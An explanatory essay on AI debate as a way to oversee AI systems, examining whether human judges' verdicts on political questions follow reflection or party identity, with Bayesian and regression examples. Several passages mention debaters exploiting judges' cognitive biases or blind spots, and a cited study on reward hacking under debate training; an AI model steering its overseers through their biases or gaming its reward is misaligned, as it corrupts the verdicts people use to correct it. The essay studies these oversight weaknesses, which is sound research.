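# Testing whether AI debate verdicts track reflection or political identity

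## AI debate and why its judges' politics matter

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Developers can use the judge's choice, called the verdict, to train the systems by rewarding the winner, so whatever sways judges also shapes the systems they judge. On a politically charged question, the verdict may match what the judge would conclude on reflection, or it may follow the judge's political identity, meaning the judge's attachment to a party or political group. The verdict looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes further tests.

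### How a debate runs

In the original proposal, both systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to choose the system that said the most useful true thing, reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss, and each system is trained to win as often as it can.

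Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge favours Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange leaves out beaches, prices and most other considerations. If both debaters are strong, each will have picked its best line of argument, so the result is evidence about how the other lines would have gone.

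People cannot judge every debate that training requires, so the 2018 proposal includes a second model, a reward predictor, which learns to imitate human verdicts and judges most of the debates. A predictor trained on partisan verdicts would also give partisan verdicts in debates that no person reads. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, so users would see answers shaped by those verdicts without seeing the opposing arguments.

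Later experiments vary the format, though most assign the two sides in advance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of one model argue over three rounds while a human judge could question either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write at the same time, in three turns of at most 100 words, and swapped the order of the arguments to cancel any advantage of position. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts as the reward in training. When they weakened the judge, an extra rebuttal turn helped more and made up for part of the judge's lost ability.

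Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is typically wrong half the time. Consultancy has no opponent to expose a misleading argument, so the difference in judges' accuracy between the two procedures roughly measures what the opponent contributes. Carro and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and did not rise with consultancy.

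### The assumption that truth is easier to defend

AI debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, so rewarding the debater who wins also rewards honesty.

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Suppose one system, Alice, states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. She must then split her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, can say which. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. In general, with perfect play and a judge capable only of quick calculations, debate can settle any problem in the class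 PSPACE, which includes problems far too large for the judge to solve alone.

The proof assumes a judge with limited abilities who makes no errors within those limits, and the 2018 paper identifies this assumption as a gap in the theory. The paper's only experiment with trained components also used an impartial judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the classifier had no political allegiance and no stake in which digit was correct.

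Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 participants one AI debate each about a detective puzzle with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a bias, such as needless jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers applied the rhetoric equally to the right and the wrong accusation, but they kept only debates in which it had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Participants also had no personal stake in the puzzles. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already asked whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

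### Early warnings about biased judges

The proposal raises the question of whether any argument from Bob can undo a falsehood that Alice opens with and the judge already believes. The concern is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes instead of by its logic. The format may make this worse, because a debate follows a single line of argument, and that line may depend on a premise that both AI systems accept and the judge rejects.

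Irving and colleagues listed several possible remedies, including majority votes, more weight for better judges, training, and instructions that direct people to what is known instead of what they believe. They also suggested working out which questions people cannot judge reliably and avoiding them. They expected well-trained debaters to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to increase and hurt otherwise. They were unsure about moral questions. They wrote that a reader could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments.

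Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. Debates could end up unbiased if a biased human judge is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias, but could end up more biased than the judge was at the start if the judge welcomes statements that reinforce it. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, but called this only an intuition and did not claim to know which side of it most people fall on. The failings they named included in-group bias, the favouring of one's own group.

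Adding judges does not necessarily solve this. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer toward a judge's blind spots, and that juries help when jurors' errors are largely unrelated but can amplify errors that jurors share. Party loyalty is an obvious possible source of shared errors, since a jury drawn from one party may agree closely for reasons that have little to do with the arguments.

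### Questions with no answer key

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answer. Rahman and colleagues chose disputed claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with opposed beliefs. Even they could score each verdict against labels based on scientific papers, but many political questions have no such labels.

Suppose a city council is considering an ordinance that would ban carrying concealed handguns in public. One AI system argues for the ordinance and another argues against it. Democrats and Republicans read the same transcript and give their verdicts. In the United States, a verdict for the ordinance is congenial to most Democrats, meaning favourable to their political group, and uncongenial to most Republicans. Part of the dispute is factual, such as whether these bans reduce shootings. Part of it is about how much weight to give public safety against the freedom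 to carry a weapon for self-defence, which data alone can't settle.

If 80% of the Democrats side with the ordinance and 80% of the Republicans side against it, nobody can say which group was more accurate. Irving and Askell pointed out that researchers cannot score the result of a debate unless they can learn the right answer in some other way. They advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know, and accepted that value-laden questions would be harder. The ordinance debate fits well with what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call "fuzzy tasks" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, meaning work that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

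Although researchers cannot check whether the verdict is accurate, they can still study what produced it. A verdict is identity-driven if it would have changed had the same arguments meant something different to the judge's political group. The split in the example does not show that any verdict was identity-driven, because Democrats and Republicans may also differ in their values and in their prior beliefs about whether bans work.

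Irving and Askell describe an experiment that shows how to make progress when the right answers are only partly known. Economists sent employers about 5,000 résumés under randomly assigned names, some typical of White Americans and some of African Americans, and the name changed the chance of a reply. No one knew which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should not matter. Irving and Askell suggested adding a few steps of debate to see whether the bias shrinks. Likewise, researchers do not need to know whether the city should adopt the ordinance to test whether a judge's verdict changes when only the political meaning of the arguments changes.

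In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on subjective questions before an AI judge. They called measuring judges' prior beliefs and biases a promising next step, but noted that the field has no agreed method for doing so.

### The reflective verdict

To call a verdict identity-driven, we need to say what it should have followed instead. Irving and Askell's target is the answer a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, and if someone had pointed out their biases. They borrow this idea from philosophy, where it is called reflective equilibrium. A more modest version is enough for studying debate. The reflective verdict is the one a judge would reach with enough time, information and exposure to opposing arguments.

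These ingredients can have quite different effects, so a study that changes them all at once cannot show which one mattered. A judge with an extra week to consider the ordinance might notice a weak argument, or might spend the week finding better reasons for a first reaction. Information about shootings in cities with similar bans could correct a mistaken belief, unless the judge looks only for studies that suit one side. Exposure to opponents means hearing the other side's case and its replies to one's own. A debate provides some of this exposure, but it lasts only minutes and includes only the information the debaters select. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats the value of more time and the value of discussion as separate open questions.

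In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that time and information are enough. They asked 106 people in the United Kingdom to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then saw an AI model's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research guidance that the same model wrote to help them check its answer.

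The guidance did not improve accuracy. Participants who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone was right on 75%, so participants' research did no better than accepting its answer every time. The research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model.

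Recchia and colleagues read this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable, since a careful search that turns up no objection is weak evidence that an answer is right. But the searches were often poorly aimed. On the questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Bias may not be the only reason the guidance failed to help. The researchers also point to its middling quality and to how specialised the subjects were. The experiment shows that people can grow more confident in a wrong answer even when they have time and sources and are trying to check it. It involved neither a multi-turn debate nor a political question, so it cannot show how partisans would judge the ordinance. A partisan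 judge may start from a party's answer rather than a machine's, and may be more attached to it.

Nobody can observe a reflective verdict directly, and it may not be the same for everyone. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between people and cultures to persist after any amount of reflection, so two judges who reflect fully on the ordinance could still disagree. Researchers therefore need a practical substitute. A post from UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a form of debate that tolerates a small share of human errors. When a commenter asked how anyone could verify that share without true answers, one reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. For political questions, the nearest equivalent is a deliberative verdict, which a judge gives after extended, informed discussion.

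Seven tests help to show what produced a verdict. Researchers have run few of them on AI debates, so much of the evidence comes from political psychology, law and research on AI persuasion. Applied to the ordinance, the tests ask:

- When Democrats and Republicans judge the same transcript, do their verdicts differ by more than their prior beliefs and values would explain?
- Does a judge who accepts a piece of evidence when it favours the ordinance also accept equally strong evidence against it?
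- Does the verdict change when researchers remove or swap the party labels and sources in the transcript and leave the arguments alone?
- Do the debaters argue differently when they learn that the judge belongs to the other party?
- Do the transcripts, and the reasons that judges give, deal with the evidence or with political groups?
- Does a judge reach the same verdict again after a delay?
- Does extended deliberation change a quick verdict, and in which direction?

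## Separating identity from evidence, prior beliefs and values

Judges can split along party lines because their prior beliefs and values differ, even if political identity has no effect on their verdicts. A test for identity therefore needs a model of how a judge who only wanted the right answer would respond to the debate.

Partisans often fight hardest over facts. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, pointed out that Democrats and Republicans argue less about prayer in public schools than about whether letting citizens carry concealed handguns raises or lowers the homicide rate. Opinions on handguns, climate change and nuclear waste also tend to go together along party lines, although the evidence on one has no bearing on the others. Kahan thinks the best explanation is that these beliefs have become badges of group membership. Others think people in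 the same party simply trust the same sources.

### Bayes' rule and two kinds of disagreement

Bayes' rule describes how a new piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Prior odds of 4:1 mean that a judge thinks a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 80%. The likelihood ratio measures the weight of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the AI system defending the ordinance cites a comparison of cities with and without handgun bans, and the result is three times as probable if bans reduce shootings as if they do not. The likelihood ratio is then 3.

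The table shows two pairs of judges who read about this comparison. The judges in one pair start with very different beliefs but give the evidence the same weight, while those in the other start with the same beliefs but interpret the evidence in opposite ways.

| Judge | Prior odds that the ban works | Likelihood ratio the judge uses | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
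| Democrat, different priors | 4:1 | 3 | 12:1 | 92% |
| Republican, different priors | 1:4 | 3 | 3:4 | 43% |
| Democrat, equal priors | 1:1 | 3 | 3:1 | 75% |
| Republican, equal priors | 1:1 | 1/3 | 1:3 | 25% |

If the verdict depends only on whether the ban probably works, both pairs split along party lines, and the verdicts alone can't distinguish them. The pairs differ in how the judges' beliefs changed. In the pair with different priors, the Democrat, who began at 4:1, had odds 16 times as high as the Republican's both before and after the debate, so the two judges agree completely about how strong the evidence is. In the pair that started with equal odds, the Democrat's odds end up nine times as high as the Republican's. Asking judges for a probability both before and after the debate therefore reveals much more than asking only for a verdict.

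The gap between the parties can grow even when nobody treats the evidence unfairly. Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study supporting human-caused climate change. All six give the study a likelihood ratio of 3 on first reading. Two of the Republicans had read it before the experiment, so their prior beliefs already include it and reading it again changes nothing. The third Republican starts with odds of 1:100 and moves only from 1% to 3%. The Democrats are new to the study and start nearer 50%, where the same evidence shifts a probability further. When Kahan's figures are averaged for each party, the gap grows from 38 to 55 percentage points.

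The same could easily happen in a debate about handguns. Judges who follow the issue will have heard most of the arguments already, so they may barely change their minds. Researchers can ask each judge which arguments were new to them, or use questions that few people have thought about.

### What sets the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to determine the likelihood ratio, and Kahan distinguishes kinds of bias by what the ratio depends on. An unbiased judge bases it on criteria that tend to lead to the truth, such as how well a study controlled for other causes, regardless of whether the result is welcome or expected. With confirmation bias, the ratio depends on the prior belief, so a judge who doubts that bans work finds fault with the comparison of cities because the result suggests that they do. In identity-protective reasoning, the ratio depends on the judge's group.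 The judge credits or dismisses the comparison, usually without noticing, based on whether accepting it would fit the beliefs of people whose good opinion matters to the judge.

Kahan notes that people with pure confirmation bias, who weigh new evidence entirely by what they already believe, will never change their minds, whatever valid evidence they meet. If they also apply some independent standards, they will still move toward the truth, but confirmation bias will slow them down.

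Identity-protective reasoning is easy to mistake for confirmation bias. A Republican who has absorbed the party's view of handgun bans will doubt that bans work, and will also give little weight to evidence that they do. Loyalty to the group may have caused both, even though the prior belief appears to have caused the low weight. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to change what the evidence means for the group without changing the prior belief, or find a question on which people have no prior belief.

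Kahan cites experiments of both types. In one, people who favoured free markets, and therefore tended to doubt climate change, rated evidence for it as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological response that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People suspicious of markets found the same evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for tighter limits. The geoengineering material had no bearing on whether the climate was warming, so prior beliefs about warming don't obviously explain the change. Other experiments gave people information about the risks of nanotechnology, which few had heard of. Those who read it divided along political lines more than those who did not.

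The geoengineering result is more persuasive than the nanotechnology result. People with no opinion about nanotechnology may still have opinions about industry, regulators and new technologies in general, and could reasonably use them to interpret unfamiliar information. That would produce a political split even if people had no concern for their group.

Identity-protective reasoning may also benefit the person who does it. An ordinary citizen's belief about handguns has almost no effect on policy or on their own safety, but they can lose friends by holding a belief those friends reject. Kahan argues that it can therefore be rational to reason in a way that protects those friendships. A debate judge is in a similar position if one verdict among thousands makes little difference to how an AI system turns out. But developers train on all of those verdicts, so the combined effect could be large.

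### The case that partisans only trust different sources

Kahan's definitions are clear, but it is hard to show which one describes a real person. Gerber and Green (1999) argued in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* that most studies said to show biased learning fit an unbiased Bayesian model as well, or were too loosely designed to be evidence for or against bias.

Gerber and Green give the example of a manager who has heard from a dozen co-workers that an employee is doing a bad job. If one more co-worker calls the employee very capable, the manager will probably conclude that this report is mistaken, and has good reason to, even though its source is as reliable as the others. Likewise, a judge who has seen a lot of evidence against handgun bans may call a favourable study unconvincing without being biased. A Bayesian judge would still move a little in the study's direction. Gerber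 and Green conclude that the only compelling test is to measure people's beliefs before and after they see the evidence, rather than ask how convincing they find it.

Their model treats a belief as an estimate with some uncertainty around it:

new estimate = old estimate + (evidence − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

The variances σ₀² and σ₁² measure the judge's uncertainty about the old estimate and the evidence, respectively. Suppose a judge thinks a ban would have no effect, and the debate presents a study in which shootings fell by 10%. If the two uncertainties are equal, the judge now expects a 5% fall, halfway between the two estimates. Gerber and Green represent partisan bias by shrinking unwelcome news before it enters the formula. A partisan who shrinks it by half treats the 10% fall as 5% and so expects a 2.5% fall.

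A second judge has no partisan bias but considers the study three times as uncertain as the old estimate. This judge moves only a quarter of the way toward the study and also ends at 2.5%, because the source seemed weak rather than because the news was unwelcome. The formula leaves the partisan more certain of the new estimate than the second judge, but even that difference disappears if the partisan exaggerates the study's weaknesses instead of shrinking its result.

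Someone who rejects a scientific report on climate change may want it to be false, or may want the truth and distrust scientists. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call the difficulty of telling these apart the observational equivalence problem. In their terms, the first person has a directional goal, which is to reach a particular conclusion, and the second has an accuracy goal, which is to be right. People judge whether a source is trustworthy partly by whether it seems to share their values, so even those with an accuracy goal will often trust sources on their own side. Druckman and McGrath say there is little clear evidence on whether directional reasoning is common or rare.

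Their argument even covers people who move in the opposite direction from the evidence. If a Republican hears a Democratic politician address other Democrats, and believes that the speaker is well informed but has opposed interests, the Republican may sensibly infer that it is best to do the reverse of what the speaker advises. This reversal, called backfire, is uncommon. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) describes five experiments by Wood and Porter, covering more than 10,000 people and 52 political topics, and none of the experiments produced backfire. Tappin and Gadsby add that evidence which fits an unbiased Bayesian model does not support that model, because it can fit almost any pattern if researchers may choose the priors and likelihood ratios afterwards. They recommend measuring people's confidence in their prior beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves,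 which would limit that freedom.

Gerber and Green also looked for bias outside the laboratory, by comparing how yearly approval of the US president changed among Democrats, Republicans and Independents from 1953 to 1988. If partisans filter out bad news about their own side, their approval should respond less when Independents turn against their party. Gerber and Green found no statistically detectable sign of this, and the yearly changes among Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.77. This is good evidence that partisans don't ignore unwelcome news altogether. It is weaker evidence about debates, because the data end in 1988 and annual averages could hide a bias that lasts for an hour, which may be all the time a judge has.

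Partisans can respond to events and still be biased. In *Beyond the Running Tally*, Bartels (2002) discusses an earlier finding that, when people rated the government's economic performance, a perceived improvement in business conditions could almost cancel out the effect of strong loyalty to the opposing party. Bartels points out that this finding, which political scientists had welcomed as good news about voters, presupposes partisan bias and shows only that reality can offset it.

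### The reply from defenders of motivated reasoning

Defenders of the view that partisanship biases reasoning accept that an explanation based on trust can fit most of the data. But they argue that this is weak support for it, because almost any behaviour can look like a search for truth if you attribute the right beliefs to people. They think a good theory should also explain why partisans tend to be wrong in ways that flatter their own party, which differences in sources of information do not explain by themselves. They also find it odd that so many people would rely on outlets with an obvious slant if they wanted only accuracy.

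The defenders compare a partisan to a press secretary, who rarely invents facts but presents them in whatever way helps the employer. This would explain why partisans accept clear evidence but stay divided. During the Iraq war, Democratic and Republican voters came to agree on how many American soldiers had died, but disagreed about whether the number was high or low. When the economy is plainly bad, partisans acknowledge it and argue about who is to blame. People also accept alarming claims about threats that their party promises to fight, which is hard to explain if they believe only what they want to be true. Similar patterns appear among sports fans and in ethnic conflicts, where the sources of information are quite different.

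This reply makes a fairly strong case that group loyalty biases political thinking in general, though some of its examples are ambiguous. For instance, whether a number of deaths is high depends partly on what a war is for, which is a question of values. The reply also gives researchers little help in explaining an individual verdict, because a Republican who rejects the comparison of cities might be defending a party position or might have read a good critique of the comparison.

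Experiments that change people's goals come closer to an answer. Druckman and McGrath describe one by Bolsen and colleagues about a US energy law passed in 2007. Participants read about the law and saw an endorsement from Democrats, an endorsement from Republicans, or none. Those told that they would have to justify their position on the law showed no sign of following the endorsements. Those given no such instruction supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. If people followed endorsements only because they were useful information, those prompted to be accurate should still have used them. But the instruction might also have led people to read the law's details more closely and so rely less on shortcuts. Druckman and McGrath add that people rarely get such instructions outside a survey.

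Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, test for partisan motivated reasoning by varying the order of information instead. A Bayesian should reach the same final belief whichever of two pieces of evidence arrives first. But if learning that a party supports a ballot proposition makes people want the proposition to be good, it may change how they treat the evidence they see next. Their first study randomly varied which party's endorsements people saw and when they saw them. The same method would suit AI debate, with some judges learning the parties' positions on the ordinance before they read the transcript and others afterwards. Because people also tend to remember best what they read last, an order effect would be stronger evidence of political identity if it depended on which party made the endorsement.

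It is also unclear whether careful thinkers are less prone to this bias, which matters for the idea of a reflective verdict. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, cite several studies in which the people most inclined to effortful, analytical thinking were the most likely to interpret information in line with their group. *Bayesian or biased?*, by contrast, compares people's updated political beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian and finds that more analytical thinkers came closer to that benchmark. More analytical partisans may differ more in their conclusions because they know more, or because they are better at defending their side. Comparing their beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark is a better way to separate these explanations than measuring how much they disagree, provided that their prior beliefs are measured well.

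### When values explain the verdict

Two judges with identical beliefs may reach different verdicts without either being biased, because they may value the same outcomes differently. Suppose both think there is a 75% chance that the ordinance would reduce shootings, and both value that reduction at 10 points. If the ordinance has no benefit when it fails to reduce shootings, its expected benefit is 7.5 points. A judge who subtracts 4 points for the lost freedom to carry a gun would support the ordinance, while one who subtracts 8 would oppose it.

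New evidence can even push such people further apart. Gerber and Green describe voters who learn both that the death penalty deters murder and that courts sometimes sentence innocent people to death. A voter who cares most about preventing murder may become more supportive, while one horrified by wrongful executions may become less so, even though both have revised their factual beliefs in the same way. Gerber and Green advise holding tastes constant. If half of a college dormitory dislikes Mexican food, reviews on taco day can be mixed without anyone's perception being biased, so the test for bias is how the reviews change when a gourmet chef cooks the same dish.

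Researchers therefore need to decide which values a verdict may properly depend on. Kahan and colleagues address this for court judges, whom critics often accuse of deciding cases politically. They distinguish values intrinsic to law, which legal reasoning calls for, from values extrinsic to it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade but leaves courts to work out what that means. Justice William Douglas thought the law should keep economic power from concentrating, while Robert Bork thought it should protect consumer welfare. Each man's view suited his politics, but both views were legitimate attempts to say what the law was for. If either man had decided a case by the parties' religion, or to help a presidential candidate, he would have relied on extrinsic values, which lawyers don't accept as reasons for a decision.

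Many studies of court judges don't make this distinction. They code each ruling as liberal or conservative according to who won, so a court judge with a sincere theory of antitrust law looks the same as one doing a favour for a party. Kahan and colleagues criticise an experiment by Redding and Reppucci on similar grounds. The experiment gave court judges and law students social science research on whether the death penalty deters crime. In both groups, people's politics and existing opinions were related to whether they treated the research as decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional.

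Kahan and colleagues find two problems with reading this as bias. First, the experiment in effect measured whether people changed their minds when they met contrary evidence, and they may have kept their views because they had already seen similar studies or knew of stronger ones on the other side. Second, whether the death penalty deters crime does not settle whether it is constitutional, which depends on moral considerations that are a proper part of law and tend to vary with political outlook. A court judge could accept the research in full and still rule against the death penalty as cruel. The experiment also asked whether the research should be admissible as evidence, which is a better measure of bias because the answer depends much less on what someone thinks of the death penalty. Politics influenced the students' answers to that question but not the court judges'. Kahan and colleagues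 then ran their own experiment with court judges, designed to avoid both problems.

In an AI debate, what counts as intrinsic depends largely on how the question is worded. The value judges place on carrying a gun is extrinsic to whether the ordinance would reduce shootings, but intrinsic to whether the city should adopt it. Asking the two questions separately would show whether judges disagree about the ordinance's effects or only about adopting it. The distinction is harder to apply to politics than to law, because lawyers share training and precedents that rule out some reasons, while citizens have not agreed on which reasons to exclude.

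### Three hard cases

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a state should allow abortion until the twentieth week of pregnancy. Two judges accept the same medical facts. One believes that a fetus at that stage has a right to life, the other believes that the decision belongs to the pregnant woman, and they reach opposite verdicts that match their parties' positions. Values properly decide this question, so the split alone is not evidence that identity drove the verdicts. Either verdict would be identity-driven if the judge would have reversed it had their party taken the opposite position. Values have less bearing on a factual question within the same debate, such as how often a procedure causes complications. If judges' estimates of the complication rate depend on which side the figure helps, their moral views do not justify the difference.

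Judges who defer to a trusted party are harder to classify. A judge might find the studies of handgun bans too technical and support the ordinance because the Democratic Party does. Whether this is reasonable depends on how informative the party's support is. If the party endorses 60% of the gun ordinances that would reduce shootings and only 30% of those that would not, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. A judge who started at even odds should then be 67% confident that the ordinance would reduce shootings. If the party endorses every gun restriction, effective or not, the ratio is 1 and its endorsement is no evidence that the ordinance would work.

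The deferring judge's verdict is identity-driven in the sense used here, because it would change if the party switched sides. But the judge may still be reasoning well, and an identity-driven verdict can match the reflective one if the party has a good record on the subject. Researchers could ask the judge how often the party is right about guns, then check whether the party's position shifts the verdict by about as much as that answer warrants. They could also test whether the judge gives the same weight to a non-partisan body with the same record. A judge who follows the party much further than its record justifies is probably not using it only as a source of information.

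Druckman and McGrath add that a party label may change what people say without changing what they think. Someone may support a policy on a survey to cheer for a party, as a fan might predict a win for a weak team. Gerber and Green had a similar doubt about economic surveys, in which more Democrats than Republicans said that the economy had improved in 1980, under a Democratic president, and more Republicans than Democrats said so in 1992, under a Republican one. Gerber and Green asked whether people's spending and investment matched what they said. A debate judge can also give a verdict to cheer for a party, and that verdict would mislead a system trained on it even if the judge privately knew it was wrong.

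In the last case, the judge values belonging to the group for its own sake. A judge from a rural community where hunting and carrying guns are part of family life may oppose the ordinance partly out of loyalty to that community. A ban would burden people the judge knows, and a city should consider that burden whoever bears it, so the community's interests are intrinsic to the decision. The judge may also fear that supporting the ban would look like a betrayal. Concern for their own standing in the community gives the judge a reason to avoid saying yes in public, but it is extrinsic because it has no bearing on what the city should do. In practice, the judge may be unable to say which of these reasons mattered more.

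Standard measures do not separate values from political identity well. Druckman and McGrath treat protecting a value as closely related to protecting group membership. Kahan regards party, ideology, religion and region as imperfect indicators of one underlying disposition, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them is the real cause. That may be sensible for predicting opinions, but it makes it hard to tell whether a verdict came from a person's values or from loyalty to people who share them. Randomly assigning people to new groups avoids this problem because those groups have no shared history or values.

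### A working criterion and its limits

Researchers can check whether a verdict changes when they alter a feature that both sides would call irrelevant, as the résumé experiment described earlier did with applicants' names. In the ordinance debate, one system might cite a city's crime figures and mention in passing that the mayor is a Democrat. Other judges would read the same transcript with a Republican mayor. Before the experiment, researchers could ask a separate group of Democrats and Republicans whether the mayor's party should affect what the figures show. If most in both parties say no, but verdicts still differ between the two versions, neither the evidence nor any value that judges admit to using explains the difference.

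With this criterion, researchers don't have to measure all of the judges' priors, values and trusted sources, which is a large practical advantage. If they assign the two versions at random, the judges who read each one will be similar in these respects on average.

The criterion works less well when the sides disagree about what is relevant. For example, a voter who defers to a party considers its endorsement good evidence, while others consider it a distraction. A feature that seems irrelevant may also carry information. Readers might assume that a city with a Republican mayor has looser gun laws, and so interpret its crime figures differently. Describing the city's laws in both versions would reduce this problem. The criterion also rules out some tempting changes, such as reversing a study's conclusion, which is relevant because people may reasonably doubt a surprising result. In *Thinking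 clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that common experimental designs don't support the causal conclusions researchers draw from them.

An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence than a changed one. Most American judges already know which party favours gun control, so changing a small detail about a mayor in the transcript may not change the debate's political meaning. A strong prior can also hide a real effect. Suppose a judge starts with odds of 9:1 that the ban works, and gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 3 in one version and 1/3 in the other. The posterior odds are 27:1 and 3:1, so the judge supports the ordinance both times. But the probability falls from 96% to 75%, and a confidence rating could detect this difference.

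## Comparing verdicts between judges of different politics

The simplest test is to give the same debates to judges of different politics and compare their verdicts. This requires enough judges from each party but no special transcripts. The comparison is much more informative when researchers also vary something about the debate, such as the strength of one side's evidence, and check whether Democrats' and Republicans' verdicts shift by the same amount.

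### The interaction model

Suppose researchers prepare two versions of the ordinance debate. In one, the AI system defending the ordinance cites a weak study, which compares two cities over a single year. In the other, it cites a strong study of 40 cities over ten years. Both studies report the same fall in shootings, and the rest of the transcript is identical. Each judge reads one version, chosen at random. In this invented example, the following shares of judges side with the ordinance:

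| Judges | Weak study | Strong study |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 75% |
| Republicans | 40% | 50% |

A verdict can take only two values, so researchers usually analyse it with logistic regression, which models the odds of a verdict:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂S + β₃(R × S)

Here p is the probability that a judge sides with the ordinance. R is 1 for a Republican judge and 0 for a Democrat, and S is 1 for the strong study and 0 for the weak one. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so exponentiating β₀ gives odds, and exponentiating each of the others gives an odds ratio, which is one set of odds divided by another.

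| Coefficient | Value after undoing the logarithm | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 1.5 | The odds that a Democrat who read the weak study sides with the ordinance (60% to 40%) |
| β₁ | 0.44 | Republicans' odds divided by Democrats' odds, among judges who read the weak study |
| β₂ | 2 | The strong study's effect on Democrats, whose odds double from 1.5 to 3 |
| β₃ | 0.75 | The strong study's effect on Republicans (their odds rise 1.5 times) divided by its effect on Democrats (2 times) |

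β₃ is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the strong study had the same effect on both parties. Here it had less effect on Republicans.

In this model, β₁ is the gap between the parties among judges who read the weak study, though people often misread it as the average gap. If the researchers coded the strong study as 0 instead, β₁ would be the gap among judges who read the strong study.

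A gap between the parties shows very little on its own, because prior beliefs and values can divide them before they read the debate. The interaction is more useful because these starting differences affect both versions. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so β₃ should be zero if both parties give the two studies the same weight.

This correspondence is exact for the probabilities judges have in mind, but only rough for verdicts. If many Republicans are close to undecided and most Democrats are not, the same change in belief will flip more Republican verdicts. Researchers who collect probabilities or confidence ratings can avoid much of this problem by running the same regression on those.

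Whether the two groups appear to respond differently also depends on the scale. If the strong study had doubled the Republicans' odds too, their support would have risen from 40% to 57%. There would be no interaction in odds, but in percentage points Republicans would appear to have responded slightly more than Democrats (17 points against 15). The same doubling would move a group that started at 90% only to 95%. It is therefore best to choose the scale before seeing the results.

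### From an interaction to political identity

Even a clear interaction may not come from political identity. Republicans in the example may have discounted the strong study because they already doubted its conclusion, which would be confirmation bias. To check, researchers can ask for each judge's prior belief before the debate, written B, and let it have an interaction of its own:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂S + β₃(R × S) + β₄B + β₅(B × S)

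If β₃ falls to about zero in this larger model, differences in prior belief can account for the parties' different responses. If β₃ stays the same, something else about being a Republican matters, possibly identity. Neither result is conclusive, because party loyalty may have shaped the prior belief.

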